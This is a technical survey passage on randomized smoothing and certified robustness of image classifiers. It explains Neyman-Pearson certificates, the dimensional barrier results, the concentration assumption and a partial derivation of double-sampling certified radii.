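# Concentration assumptions on base classifiers in certified robustness: definition, certified radii and realism

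## Randomized smoothing and why its radius does not grow with dimension

A classifier assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. When the classifier is a neural network, an attacker can usually make it give a wrong answer by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Many defences were tested only by experiment, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. In certified robustness, researchers instead try to prove that no change to a given input within a certain distance can alter the answer. Randomized smoothing, the main method of this kind for large networks, adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer.

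The proofs behind randomized smoothing assume nothing about the network, so the certified radius stays about the same as inputs get larger. A concentration assumption makes the result less general by supposing that the network is correct at almost every point of a ball around the input. Under this assumption, one can prove a radius that grows with the square root of the number of input values.

An input x is a list of d numbers, here pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and d is its dimension. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has d = 784. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has d = 3,072. ImageNet, with photographs of a thousand kinds of object, has d = 150,528 at 224 × 224 pixels. The base classifier f is the original network, or any other function from inputs to classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized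 Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g as

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε has d independent Gaussian coordinates, each with standard deviation σ, the noise level. A certified radius at x is a number r such that g(x + δ) is provably the true class for every perturbation δ shorter than r. Length means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared coordinates, unless stated otherwise.

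A larger σ lowers accuracy but allows larger certified radii. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of test images correctly, and 49% were certifiably correct out to radius 0.5. With σ = 1.00, accuracy fell to 44%, but 12% of images had a certificate out to radius 3.0.

### The worst base classifier is a half-space

Let P_A be the probability that f gives the true class on x + ε. If an attacker moves the input to x + δ, the smoothed classifier still gives the true class whenever f does so with probability above one half on x + δ + ε. A certificate based only on P_A must hold for every f with that P_A, including the one whose probability of giving the true class drops most when the input moves to x + δ.

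To build this worst f, choose the set of noise vectors z on which it is right. The set must have probability P_A under the original noise, centred on zero, and as little probability as possible under the shifted noise, centred on δ. So it should consist of the z at which the shifted density is smallest relative to the original one. For Gaussian noise that ratio is

exp((δ·z − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²),

which depends on z only through the product δ·z and rises with it. The set is therefore everything with δ·z below some threshold: a half-space, whose flat boundary stands at right angles to δ. No other set does more damage. Take any part out of the half-space and put in an equally probable part from beyond the boundary, and the density ratio on the new part is higher, so the probability under the shifted noise goes up. This exchange argument is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about the best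 test for telling two distributions apart.

The rest is one-dimensional. The component of ε along δ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so a half-space of probability P_A has its boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(P_A) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. After the shift the same component is centred on ‖δ‖, and the half-space has probability

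Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

For the worst-case half-space classifier, the probability of the top class at x + δ exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(P_A). This bound is the Neyman-Pearson certificate, and the certified radius is the distance from x to the boundary of that half-space. With σ = 0.5, a P_A of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, a P_A of 0.99 gives 1.16, and a P_A of 0.999 gives 1.55.

Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for smoothing with a smaller radius. Cohen and colleagues showed that no radius larger than theirs can be certified from the same information. For any δ longer than σΦ⁻¹(P_A), the half-space just described has the same P_A but gives a different class at x + δ. If the base classifier is linear, the certified radius equals the true distance to its decision boundary. For a neural network, the smoothed classifier's true radius may be much larger,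 but P_A alone is not enough to determine it.

Measuring the probability P_B of the runner-up class as well gives a slightly larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(P_A) − Φ⁻¹(P_B)). Certifiers usually replace P_B with 1 − P_A, which reduces the radius to σΦ⁻¹(P_A), because bounding the runner-up takes more than C times as many samples when there are C classes, according to *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

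### What sampling can establish

Nobody can compute P_A exactly for a neural network, so certification relies on an estimate. Cohen and colleagues' procedure draws 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often f returns that class. It uses the count to compute a lower confidence bound on P_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α, and puts that bound into the radius formula. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. With α = 0.001, the probability that it returns too large a radius is at most 0.1%.

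Even a perfect count leaves some doubt. If all n samples come out right, the lower bound on P_A is α^(1/n), because a classifier with a smaller P_A would produce such a run less than a fraction α of the time. For n = 100,000 this is 0.001^(1/100000) ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8. So the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a base classifier that gives the true class everywhere and whose real radius is infinite. (Cohen and colleagues round the figure to 4σ; reaching 4σ exactly would take about 218,000 samples.)

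The largest certifiable radius grows slowly with the number of samples n, roughly like the square root of log n. A perfect run certifies a radius of 2.5σ with 1,000 samples, 3.2σ with 10,000, and 4.3σ with a million.

The method has changed little since 2019. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certificates are worth for security, gives the same Monte Carlo estimate and the same radius formula, with confidence bounds in place of the true probabilities, and calls this line of certificates the best performing. Certification is also still slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time, and *RRISE* (2026), which proposes predicting the radius without sampling, still uses that figure as its reference point. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), the confidence corrections can require hundreds or thousands of passes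 through the network per input, though newer statistical tests reduce that number by stopping early. Stopping early does not raise the maximum radius that can be certified, since a run that stops after a thousand samples cannot certify beyond 2.5σ.

The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier g, but a deployed system has to estimate g's answer from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker who moves the input almost to the edge of the certified ball can bring the top two classes close to a tie, which makes the deployed system abstain often even though g's answer has not changed.

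### How long the noise is

Gaussian noise in many dimensions behaves unlike the familiar bell curve. Each coordinate of ε is most likely to be near zero, yet the vector as a whole is almost never short. Its squared length is a sum of d independent terms, each with mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴, so the sum has mean σ²d and standard deviation σ²√(2d). Taking the square root divides a small fluctuation by twice the length. The length is therefore close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about

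σ²√(2d) / (2σ√d) = σ/√2 ≈ 0.71σ,

whatever the dimension.

| Dataset | d | Typical noise length | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28σ | 0.71σ | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55σ | 0.71σ | 1.3% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388σ | 0.71σ | 0.18% |

On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, almost every noise vector has a length within about one unit of 194. The noisy copies therefore lie on a thin shell far from x, so the network's behaviour near x has almost no effect on P_A.

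A certificate of at most 3.8σ is tiny compared with these lengths. The gap arises because the half-space classifier depends only on the component of the noise along δ, which has standard deviation σ whether the input has 784 dimensions or 150,528. Two Gaussian clouds whose centres lie a few σ apart are easy to tell apart in any dimension, because one can project both onto the line between the centres, as the half-space classifier does. With P_A = 0.9, its boundary is 1.28σ from x, even though the noise is 388σ long in 150,528 dimensions.

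### From the ℓ2 norm to the ℓ∞ norm

A constant ℓ2 radius certifies a smaller ℓ∞ radius as the dimension d grows. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of a perturbation's largest coordinate, and the most common attack model limits this norm by letting the attacker change every pixel value by up to some amount s. If all d values change by s, the perturbation has ℓ2 length s√d, so an ℓ2 ball of radius r contains all the allowed perturbations only if s ≤ r/√d.

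At σ = 0.5, certifying an ℓ2 radius of 1 requires P_A = 0.977. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 9.1 levels on MNIST, 4.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on ImageNet, so the ImageNet certificate does not cover a change of one level in every pixel. The standard benchmark attack of 8 levels has an ℓ2 length of 12.2 on ImageNet, more than 24σ at σ = 0.5. A Neyman-Pearson certificate of that radius would require P_A to be within 10⁻¹³⁰ of 1, which no feasible number of samples could establish.

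### The barrier results

Gaussian noise was a convenient choice, and by 2021 four groups had shown that other distributions could improve on it only a little. In 2019 it had been reasonable to hope for a better one, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other distributions might give natural guarantees in other norms. The four groups' theorems rest on different assumptions, which anyone trying to get around them has to know.

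*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers the narrowest class of noise, in which the coordinates are independent draws from one continuous distribution symmetric about zero. Its theorem assumes that the top class has probability at least one half and applies to ℓp norms with p > 2. The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the coordinates' absolute values raised to the power p, and ℓ∞ is the limiting case. For noise of fixed variance, the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) as the dimension d grows. For ℓ∞ this rate is 1/√d, the same as dividing a constant ℓ2 radius by √d. At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the rate does not depend on d.

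Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the requirement of independent coordinates and allow any noise distribution. What they require is a guarantee that holds for every base classifier: whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than some gap γ, the smoothed answer must stay the same within ℓp distance r. A distribution with this property must look nearly the same after any shift of length r, since otherwise some base classifier could tell the shifted noise from the original. From this they deduce, for p ≥ 2, that the mean squared length of the noise is at least

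r² · d^(2 − 2/p) · (1 − γ) / (800γ²).

For p > 2, they also show that at least 99% of the coordinates need noise with variance of order d^(1 − 2/p), which is proportional to d for ℓ∞. Pixel values are bounded, so in a large enough image the noise must overwhelm the content. For ℓ∞, smoothing can therefore do little better than certifying in ℓ2 and dividing the radius by √d.

At p = 2, with γ = 0.5 and noise of mean squared length σ²d (as for Gaussian noise of level σ), their inequality becomes r ≤ 20σ. The constant is generous, since the Gaussian certificate for two classes with that gap is 0.67σ, but the bound does not depend on d. So for fixed σ, no noise distribution with that mean squared length gives an ℓ2 radius that grows with dimension and holds for every base classifier.

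In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) consider two classes and allow noise that may even change from one input to the next. They impose two conditions. The first is robustness: if a base classifier gives a class with probability at least 1/2 + s at x, it must give that class with probability at least 1/2 at every point within distance r. The second is a weak form of accuracy: for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier must have probabilities at the two that differ by at least a. This rules out noise so large that the smoothed classifier is robust only because it is nearly constant. If s/a is below a certain universal constant, then r is at most of order 1 in the ℓ2 norm and of order 1/√d in the ℓ∞ norm. Because of this limit on s/a, the theorem applies to certificates available at a modest margin over one half and need not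 cover a P_A close to 1. Gaussian noise attains these bounds on r up to constants.

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, treat the ℓ2 norm directly, for any noise with a continuous density that is symmetric about the origin. Where the Neyman-Pearson argument uses a half-space, Wu and colleagues use a sector of a ball as the bad classifier, which is easier to handle for general noise. One of their two bounds is

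r < (5/√d) · R(P_A),

where R(P_A) is the radius of the ball around the origin that holds a share P_A/(1 − 5·10⁻⁷) of the noise.

At a fixed noise level σ, the ℓ2 radius stays constant as the dimension d grows, while the ℓ∞ radius shrinks. The ball that holds most of the Gaussian noise has radius close to σ√d, which cancels the 1/√d in this bound and leaves about 5σ in every dimension. On ImageNet with P_A = 0.999, the bound is 5.03σ and the Neyman-Pearson certificate is 3.09σ. Readers often take the bound to mean that ℓ2 certificates shrink like 1/√d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes it this way and plots the decline, but its plot sets σ = 1/√d, so the noise itself gets weaker as the dimension rises.

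### Whether the noise level can grow instead

The ℓ2 bounds scale with σ, so they could grow with image size if larger images tolerate a larger σ. Cohen and colleagues argue that they do, showing the same photograph at 56 × 56 and 224 × 224 pixels under noise of level 0.5. The larger one stays far more recognisable. The arithmetic supports this argument, because averaging each 4 × 4 block of the larger image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise level. A classifier that averages first could therefore use four times the σ it would use at 56 × 56, with the same P_A, and certify four times the radius. Since the larger image has sixteen times the dimension, the radius grows with the square root of the dimension.

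This is consistent with the barriers. Enlarging two pictures by a factor of four in each direction also multiplies the ℓ2 distance between them by four, so the radius grows only in proportion to the distances. Yang and colleagues' accuracy condition, by contrast, requires inputs at distance 1 to remain distinguishable, whatever the dimension. For the ℓ∞ norm, Blum and colleagues prove that the noise must grow with √d. It is still unknown whether trained networks can tolerate such noise.

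TinyImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, so its d is 12,288, about a twelfth of ImageNet's. Li and colleagues trained models on both datasets with σ = 0.50 and plotted the distribution of P_A over 1,000 test images. They describe the two histograms as "highly similar", whereas P_A should be clearly higher on ImageNet if extra pixels made models more tolerant of noise. The same P_A at the same σ gives the same ℓ2 radius, and an ℓ∞ radius 3.5 times smaller on the larger images.

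The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers a single noise level and relies on the look of two histograms. Li and colleagues say that the two datasets differ only in dimension, but TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, and the harder task may hide some gain from the extra pixels. Still, the comparison gives no sign that higher resolution alone raises P_A, and at fixed σ a certificate based only on P_A can grow only if P_A rises.

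### The way out

All these barriers apply to certificates that use only the measured P_A. Such a certificate must hold for every base classifier consistent with that value, including the half-space, the sector of a ball and the classifier that detects a shift in the noise. The theorems do not rule out a larger certificate for a particular network about which more is known. Yang and colleagues note this at the end of their proof and suggest collecting more information about the base classifier as one way past the barrier.

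It is difficult to find information that takes little computation to collect and rules out the classifiers that keep the radius small. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that computes many statistics of the base classifier and takes about 100 times as long as methods that use P_A alone. Other researchers added the size of the gradient of the smoothed probability, but Li and colleagues consider the improvement marginal and the sampling heavy. Xia and colleagues instead change the classifier by splitting the image into two interleaved halves, smoothing a separate network on each and adding the two sets of class probabilities. If both halves reach the same probability P_A, the radius is √2·σΦ⁻¹(P_A), a gain of 41% in every dimension.

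The boundary of the half-space passes within a few σ of x, so it cuts deep into the ball that the noise shell encloses. With P_A = 0.9 on ImageNet, the half-space classifier is wrong on about one in ten of the noise vectors shorter than the median length. A network can have the same P_A but be right on almost all of those shorter vectors and make its errors further out, so measuring its accuracy on them can rule out the half-space. The concentration property makes this precise by requiring that errors inside a ball around x have probability zero. Li and colleagues' method, Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing (DSRS), uses a second noise distribution to turn information about where the errors lie into a larger radius.

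## Stating the concentration property and computing its ball

Li and colleagues define the concentration property for a base classifier f at an input x whose true class is y. It has two parameters, the noise level σ and a probability P_con between 0 and 1. The classifier has (σ, P_con)-concentration at x if

A base classifier f satisfies the concentration property at an input x with label y if P( f(x + ε) = y | ‖ε‖ ≤ T ) = 1, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I) and T is the length for which P(‖ε‖ ≤ T) = P_con.

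The concentration radius T is the length that a Gaussian noise vector stays within with probability P_con. The concentration property holds if noise no longer than T makes f give a wrong class with probability zero. With P_con = 0.5, for example, T is the median noise length, so f has to be right on the shorter half of the noise but can output any class on the longer half.

### Correct almost everywhere in a ball

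Although the definition mentions Gaussian noise, the property does not really depend on it. The Gaussian density is positive everywhere in the ball of radius T, and its smallest value there, at the surface, is

(2πσ²)^(−d/2) · exp(−T²/2σ²).

In high dimension this number is extremely small, but it is above zero. Errors that fill a volume v inside the ball have probability at least v times this number, so their probability can be zero only if their volume is zero. Conversely, a set with zero volume has probability zero under any noise that has a density. The property therefore holds exactly when f gives the true class at almost every point within distance T of x.

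σ and P_con therefore matter only through T, so two pairs of values with the same T express the same assumption. One can also state the assumption with Gaussian noise and then smooth with another distribution, as Li and colleagues do, because a classifier that is right almost everywhere in the ball is right with probability 1 under any noise that has a density and never leaves the ball. Li and colleagues check this for the generalized Gaussian, whose density is infinite at the centre of the ball. The conclusion still holds because the centre is a single point and has probability zero.

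"Almost every point" allows exceptions on sets without volume, such as isolated points, curves and surfaces. The images that a computer can store with 256 brightness levels per pixel form a finite set, which has no volume, so the definition alone would let f be wrong on all of them. But a neural network's class scores are normally continuous functions of the input. If a wrong class scores strictly higher than the true one at some point, it also does so in a small neighbourhood of that point, which has volume. For such a network, one such error inside the ball breaks the property.

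The property is defined for one classifier at one input. A network can have it at one photograph and lack it at another, so the claim "this network is concentrated" is incomplete without a radius and the share of test images at which the property holds for that radius. At each correctly classified image x, the largest T for which the property holds is the distance from x to the nearest region of errors. A certificate derived from the property covers only the input at which it holds.

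### Computing the radius

To find T, one needs the distribution of the noise length. The Gaussian density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), and the surface area of a sphere of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^(d−1). The length therefore has a density proportional to r^(d−1)·exp(−r²/2σ²). Substituting t = r²/2σ² turns this into a density proportional to t^(d/2−1)·exp(−t), which is the Gamma(d/2, 1) distribution. If G is its distribution function, then

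P(‖ε‖ ≤ T) = G(T²/2σ²), and so T = σ√(2·G⁻¹(P_con)).

In Python, scipy.stats.gamma.ppf(P_con, d/2) returns G⁻¹(P_con). The table gives T for P_con = 0.5, with the values for P_con = 0.01 and 0.99 in brackets.

| Dataset | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 (6.6–7.4) | 14.0 (13.2–14.8) | 28.0 (26.4–29.6) |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.9 (13.4–14.3) | 27.7 (26.9–28.5) | 55.4 (53.8–57.1) |
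| ImageNet | 97.0 (96.6–97.4) | 194.0 (193.2–194.8) | 388.0 (386.3–389.6) |

A formula for mental arithmetic is T ≈ σ(√d + Φ⁻¹(P_con)/√2), which agrees with the exact value to within 0.02σ for every entry above.

These balls are very large. The largest possible distance between two images, from all black to all white, is √d, or 388 on ImageNet. The ball's radius is about that large at σ = 1 and half that at σ = 0.5, so it is a serious question whether trained networks have the property at all.

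### Why P_con hardly matters

On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, raising P_con from 0.01 to 0.99 increases T only from 193.2 to 194.8, even though P_con looks like a measure of how strict the assumption is. Raising σ from 0.498 to 0.502 with P_con fixed at 0.5 produces the same change.

In high dimensions, the ball's radius T depends very little on P_con, because T grows like σ√d while the standard deviation of the noise length stays at about 0.71σ whatever the dimension d. The gap between the 1% and 99% points of the noise length is therefore about 3.3σ, which is 12% of T on MNIST, 6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.85% on ImageNet. Making the ImageNet radius 1% smaller than at P_con = 0.5 would require lowering P_con to about 2 in 100 million, and making it 10% smaller would require a P_con below 10⁻⁶⁷⁹.

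Li and colleagues prove the limiting version of this. For any fixed P_con strictly between 0 and 1, T is at least 0.995σ√d once d reaches 20,000/P_con, and for any chosen percentage, T exceeds σ√d by no more than that percentage once d is large enough. Their proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is simple but loose. On ImageNet, the proof gives the lower bound only for P_con above 0.13, whereas the exact formula gives it down to about 0.003. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have too few dimensions for the proof to apply at any P_con, though T is close to σ√d there too, as the table shows.

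The assumption is therefore mainly a claim about the radius σ√d. On ImageNet, (0.5, 0.5)-concentration and (0.5, 0.9)-concentration are nearly the same claim, with radii of 194.0 and 194.4, while doubling σ doubles the radius. A statement of the property should include T along with the two parameters, because T can be compared directly with distances between images.

The ImageNet balls for P_con = 0.01 and P_con = 0.99 have nearly the same radius, but the second has more than 10⁵⁵⁰ times the volume of the first, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface. A slightly larger T could therefore include a great many new errors if a network starts to fail near that distance. But the certified radius that follows from the property depends on distances, which barely change.

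### A version with a variable exponent

Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, generalise the definition by replacing the Gaussian with a family of distributions. The family has density proportional to

exp(−‖z‖^η / 2σ_s^η),

where the exponent η is any positive number. They set the scale σ_s so that the mean squared length stays at σ²d whatever the exponent:

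σ_s = 2^(−1/η) · √( d·Γ(d/η) / Γ((d+2)/η) ) · σ,

where Γ is the gamma function. A classifier has (σ, p, η)-concentration at x if it is right with probability 1 on noise from this distribution no longer than T, where a share p of the noise is that short. Setting η = 2 gives back the Gaussian and the original definition, with p in the role of P_con.

The same calculation as before gives the radius:

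T = σ_s · (2·Λ⁻¹(p))^(1/η),

where Λ is the distribution function of Gamma(d/η, 1). (In the statement of one theorem, Shu and colleagues print a square root in place of the power 1/η. The formula here is the one that they derive in the proof.)

In high dimension, the exponent changes the thickness of the shell in which the noise lies and leaves its radius alone. The standard deviation of the length is about σ/√η, so T ≈ σ(√d + Φ⁻¹(p)/√η) unless η is very small. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5 the radii are:

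| η | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 185.9 | 193.9 | 202.3 |
| 1 | 192.8 | 194.0 | 195.2 |
| 2 (Gaussian) | 193.2 | 194.0 | 194.8 |
| 8 | 193.6 | 194.0 | 194.4 |

The exponents here run from 1/50, the smallest for which Shu and colleagues prove a certified radius, to 8, the largest in their experiments. Across this range, T stays within about 4% of σ√d.

Shu and colleagues call their assumption "slightly less strict" than the Gaussian one. For η below 2, this is true when p is at most 0.5, because the ball is then smaller than in the Gaussian version. At p = 0.5 and η = 1, however, the ImageNet radius shrinks by less than 0.001. When p is well above 0.5, the ball is larger and the assumption is stricter.

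When σ is held fixed, the radius T grows like √d. Written in terms of σ_s, T is proportional to σ_s d^(1/η), which for η = 1 looks like much faster growth, but σ_s is proportional to σd^(1/2 − 1/η), so the product is still σ√d. Shu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their certified radii. A claim that a radius grows like d^(1/η) is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether σ or σ_s is held fixed.

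The exponent in the assumption also need not match the exponent of the smoothing noise. For their main theorem, Shu and colleagues assume the original property, with η = 2, and smooth with noise of a smaller exponent. This works because the property concerns a ball, and any noise inside the ball can be used.

### What another norm would change

Both definitions measure noise in the ℓ2 norm, so the region is a ball. This fits Gaussian noise, whose density depends only on the ℓ2 length. The same definition could use another norm, and the region would still hold a share P_con of the noise, but its shape would change. In the ℓ∞ norm it would be a cube. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, it would be the high-dimensional counterpart of an octahedron, with its corners on the axes.

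The shapes allow very different perturbations. Each region in the table contains half of the probability mass of the Gaussian noise on ImageNet, and the last two columns give the largest change the region allows to a single pixel value and to all pixel values at once.

| Norm | Shape | One value alone | All values at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Octahedron-like | 120,000σ | 0.8σ |
| ℓ2 | Ball | 388σ | 1.0σ |
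| ℓ∞ | Cube | 4.6σ | 4.6σ |

"Right on the smallest half of the noise" is ambiguous unless the norm is specified, because a classifier could be right throughout the cube and wrong in parts of the ball, or the reverse. The ball contains a smaller cube whose corners touch its surface. A classifier with the ℓ2 property is therefore right, except on a set of zero volume, when no pixel value changes by more than about σ in either direction. At σ = 0.25, that is 64 of 256 brightness levels, compared with 8 in the standard benchmark attack.

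The norm of the region and the norm of the certificate can be chosen separately. Yang and colleagues define smoothing for any noise distribution and any set of allowed perturbations. Part of the mathematics behind DSRS also applies to other norms. Li and colleagues show that their certification problem has at most one solution for a broad class of noise distributions whose density depends only on an ℓp length. But their theorem on growth with √d concerns ℓ2 balls and ℓ2 certificates.

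### A high P_A is something else

P_A is the probability that f is correct under the noise, regardless of where its errors lie. The concentration property requires f to make no errors inside the ball but does not limit errors outside it, so under Gaussian noise it guarantees only that P_A ≥ P_con.

The half-space classifier with P_A = 0.9 has the concentration property only out to its boundary at 1.28σ. Moving that boundary out to the 388σ that ImageNet requires would take an error probability of about 10⁻³²⁶⁹⁰. By contrast, a classifier that is right everywhere in the ball and wrong everywhere outside it has the property, but its P_A equals P_con, which could be 0.3. In that case, with only two classes, the Gaussian-smoothed classifier gives the wrong answer at x itself.

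P_A guarantees the concentration property at a given radius only when P_A = 1. Cohen and colleagues note that Gaussian noise reaches every point of the space, so f can be right with probability 1 only if it gives the same class almost everywhere. It then has the concentration property at every radius.

The assumption can therefore hold for one classifier and fail for another with the same P_A. A certificate that assumes concentration loses what *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls the "black-box" property of randomized smoothing.

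### Concentrated data and concentration of measure

Researchers also use "concentration" to describe data. A data distribution is concentrated if most natural images of a class lie in a region that takes up very little of the space. This describes where real images lie, while the concentration property describes what f does on images covered in artificial noise, almost none of which would occur in the data. Neither implies the other. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "dog" has the concentration property at every picture of a dog, for every radius, however the pictures are distributed. And a network can still make errors close to a training image when the data are tightly clustered.

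Concentration of measure is a body of theorems about probability in high dimension that hold for any classifier. One example is that Gaussian noise lies mostly in a thin shell, which makes P_con unimportant. The concentration property is an assumption about where f errs, and it can be false. Proofs about the property use the theorems repeatedly, so both senses of "concentration" often appear on the same page.

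The property is compatible with concentration of measure, though the two can seem to conflict. If a set holds 1% of the Gaussian noise, the points within 4.65σ of it hold at least 99%, in any dimension. So if f errs on 1% of the noise, nearly every noisy copy of x lies within 4.65σ of an error. These errors can still lie outside the ball, because the noisy copies are about σ√d away from x. On ImageNet, x may be 388σ from the nearest error while almost all of its noisy copies are within 5σ of one.

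## Deriving a certified radius from the property

The Neyman-Pearson certificate depends on the base classifier only through P_A, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* points out, so the half-space classifier gets the same radius as a network with the same P_A that errs only on the longest noise vectors. DSRS distinguishes the two by also measuring the base classifier under a second noise distribution, which gives the probability Q_A. The second noise is used only for certification, and the deployed classifier still adds only the smoothing noise.

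Li and colleagues define the DSRS radius, r_DSRS, as the largest r with this guarantee:

For every base classifier that has the given P_A and Q_A at x, the smoothed classifier gives the true class at x + δ whenever ‖δ‖ < r.

The extra condition leaves fewer classifiers for the guarantee to cover, so for the same smoothing noise r_DSRS is at least as large as the Neyman-Pearson radius. How much larger it is depends on the second distribution. If that distribution is the smoothing noise itself, Q_A equals P_A and the radius stays the same.

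To check one perturbation δ, we consider all classifiers that match the given P_A and Q_A and find the one least likely to predict the true class at x + δ. If its probability of doing so is above one half, δ cannot make the smoothed classifier wrong. When only P_A is fixed, this worst classifier predicts the true class where the shifted noise density is small relative to the original one. When both are fixed, it predicts the true class where the shifted density is below a weighted sum of the two original densities. The weights depend on P_A and Q_A, and we generally have to compute them numerically, but the concentration property lets us skip this step.

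### A second distribution that would settle the matter

Li and colleagues first consider the best possible second distribution. In a two-class problem with smoothing noise whose density is positive everywhere, let S be the set of noise vectors on which f gives the true class. If the second distribution has positive density throughout S and none elsewhere, then r_DSRS equals the true radius of the smoothed classifier, which is the distance to the nearest point where its answer changes.

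Since Q_A = 1, f must be right almost everywhere in S. P_A equals the probability of S under the smoothing noise, so S accounts for all of P_A and f must be wrong almost everywhere outside S. P_A and Q_A therefore determine f up to a set of zero volume, which lets us compute the smoothed classifier's prediction at every point. The result holds for any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. With C classes, the same argument requires C − 1 extra distributions, or 999 for ImageNet.

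Nobody can build this distribution for a neural network in a usable form. One can easily sample from it by drawing smoothing noise and discarding every vector on which f errs. But computing the certificate also requires knowing the shape of S, to work out how much of the shifted noise falls inside it, and nobody can write down a network's decision region in 150,528 dimensions. Such a description would also make Q_A unnecessary, because it would give the smoothed classifier's answers directly.

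Still, the theorem shows that one extra number can be enough if the second noise covers the right set. In practice, we want a simply shaped set on which f is almost always correct. The concentration property provides one, the ball of radius T.

### The theorem and the reduction to a ball

Suppose f has (σ, P_con)-concentration at x, with concentration radius T. Smooth f with generalized Gaussian noise whose parameter k is at least d/2 − 15 and less than d/2. As the second distribution, use the same noise restricted to lengths up to T. Li and colleagues prove that for all sufficiently large d

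r_DSRS ≥ 0.02σ√d.

The constant 0.02 is the same for every classifier, every σ and every P_con; P_con affects only how large d has to be. Although the property refers to Gaussian noise, the certified classifier is the one smoothed with generalized Gaussian noise. (With ordinary Gaussian smoothing the theorem would be false.)

The proof first shows that Q_A = 1. This holds because the second noise has a density and always lies in the ball of radius T, and by the property, f is correct at almost every point of that ball.

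Next, we drop the condition on P_A and keep only Q_A = 1. This enlarges the set of classifiers under consideration, so any radius that holds for the larger set also holds for the original one. Every classifier in the larger set is correct almost everywhere in the ball but unrestricted outside it. The worst one is therefore correct inside the ball and wrong everywhere outside it, whatever the direction of δ.

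At x + δ, this worst classifier gives the true class exactly when the shifted noise lands in the ball, which has probability

V(r) = P(‖ε + δ‖ ≤ T), where r = ‖δ‖.

The noise is the same in every direction, so only the length of δ matters, and V falls as r grows. Any r with V(r) ≥ 1/2 is a certified radius. We need to find the largest shift that keeps at least half of the noise in the ball.

Ignoring P_A sometimes does not reduce the certified radius. If f is wrong everywhere outside the ball, the ball is its exact decision region, and with two classes the largest r with V(r) ≥ 1/2 is the true radius of the smoothed classifier. Certifying a larger radius would require knowing that f is also right on some noise with norm greater than T.

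### Where the shifted noise lands

We need the distribution of the noise's length and of its direction. For the length, let m = d/2 − k, which runs from 0.5 to 15 in steps of one half. Multiplying the generalized Gaussian density by the surface area of a sphere of radius s gives a density for the length proportional to s^(2m−1)·exp(−s²/2σ'²), where σ'² = σ²d/2m. The substitution that gave a Gamma(d/2, 1) distribution for Gaussian noise now gives Gamma(m, 1):

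‖ε‖² = σ²d · t/m, where t ~ Gamma(m, 1).

The average of t/m is 1, so the mean squared length is σ²d, as for Gaussian noise. But the relative spread of the squared length depends only on m, so it does not shrink as d grows. With m = 4, the standard deviation is half the mean.

For the direction, let v be the cosine of the angle between ε and δ. Since ε points in a uniformly random direction, (1 + v)/2 follows the Beta((d−1)/2, (d−1)/2) distribution, a symmetric bell shape on the interval from 0 to 1. The cosine v has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. The length after the shift satisfies

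‖ε + δ‖² = ‖ε‖² + r² + 2r‖ε‖v.

Requiring this to be at most T² and solving for (1 + v)/2 gives the formula in the proof:

V(r) = E[ B( (T² − (ρ − r)²) / (4rρ) ) ], with ρ = σ√(dt/m),

where B is the distribution function of the Beta distribution above and the average is over t. It is a one-dimensional integral that a computer evaluates in well under a second.

In high dimension there is a shortcut. The cosine v is almost always close to zero, so nearly every noise vector is almost at right angles to δ, and the shift simply adds r² to its squared length. Half of the shifted noise then lands in the ball when r² plus the median squared length equals T². Writing M for the median length of the smoothing noise,

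r ≈ √(T² − M²).

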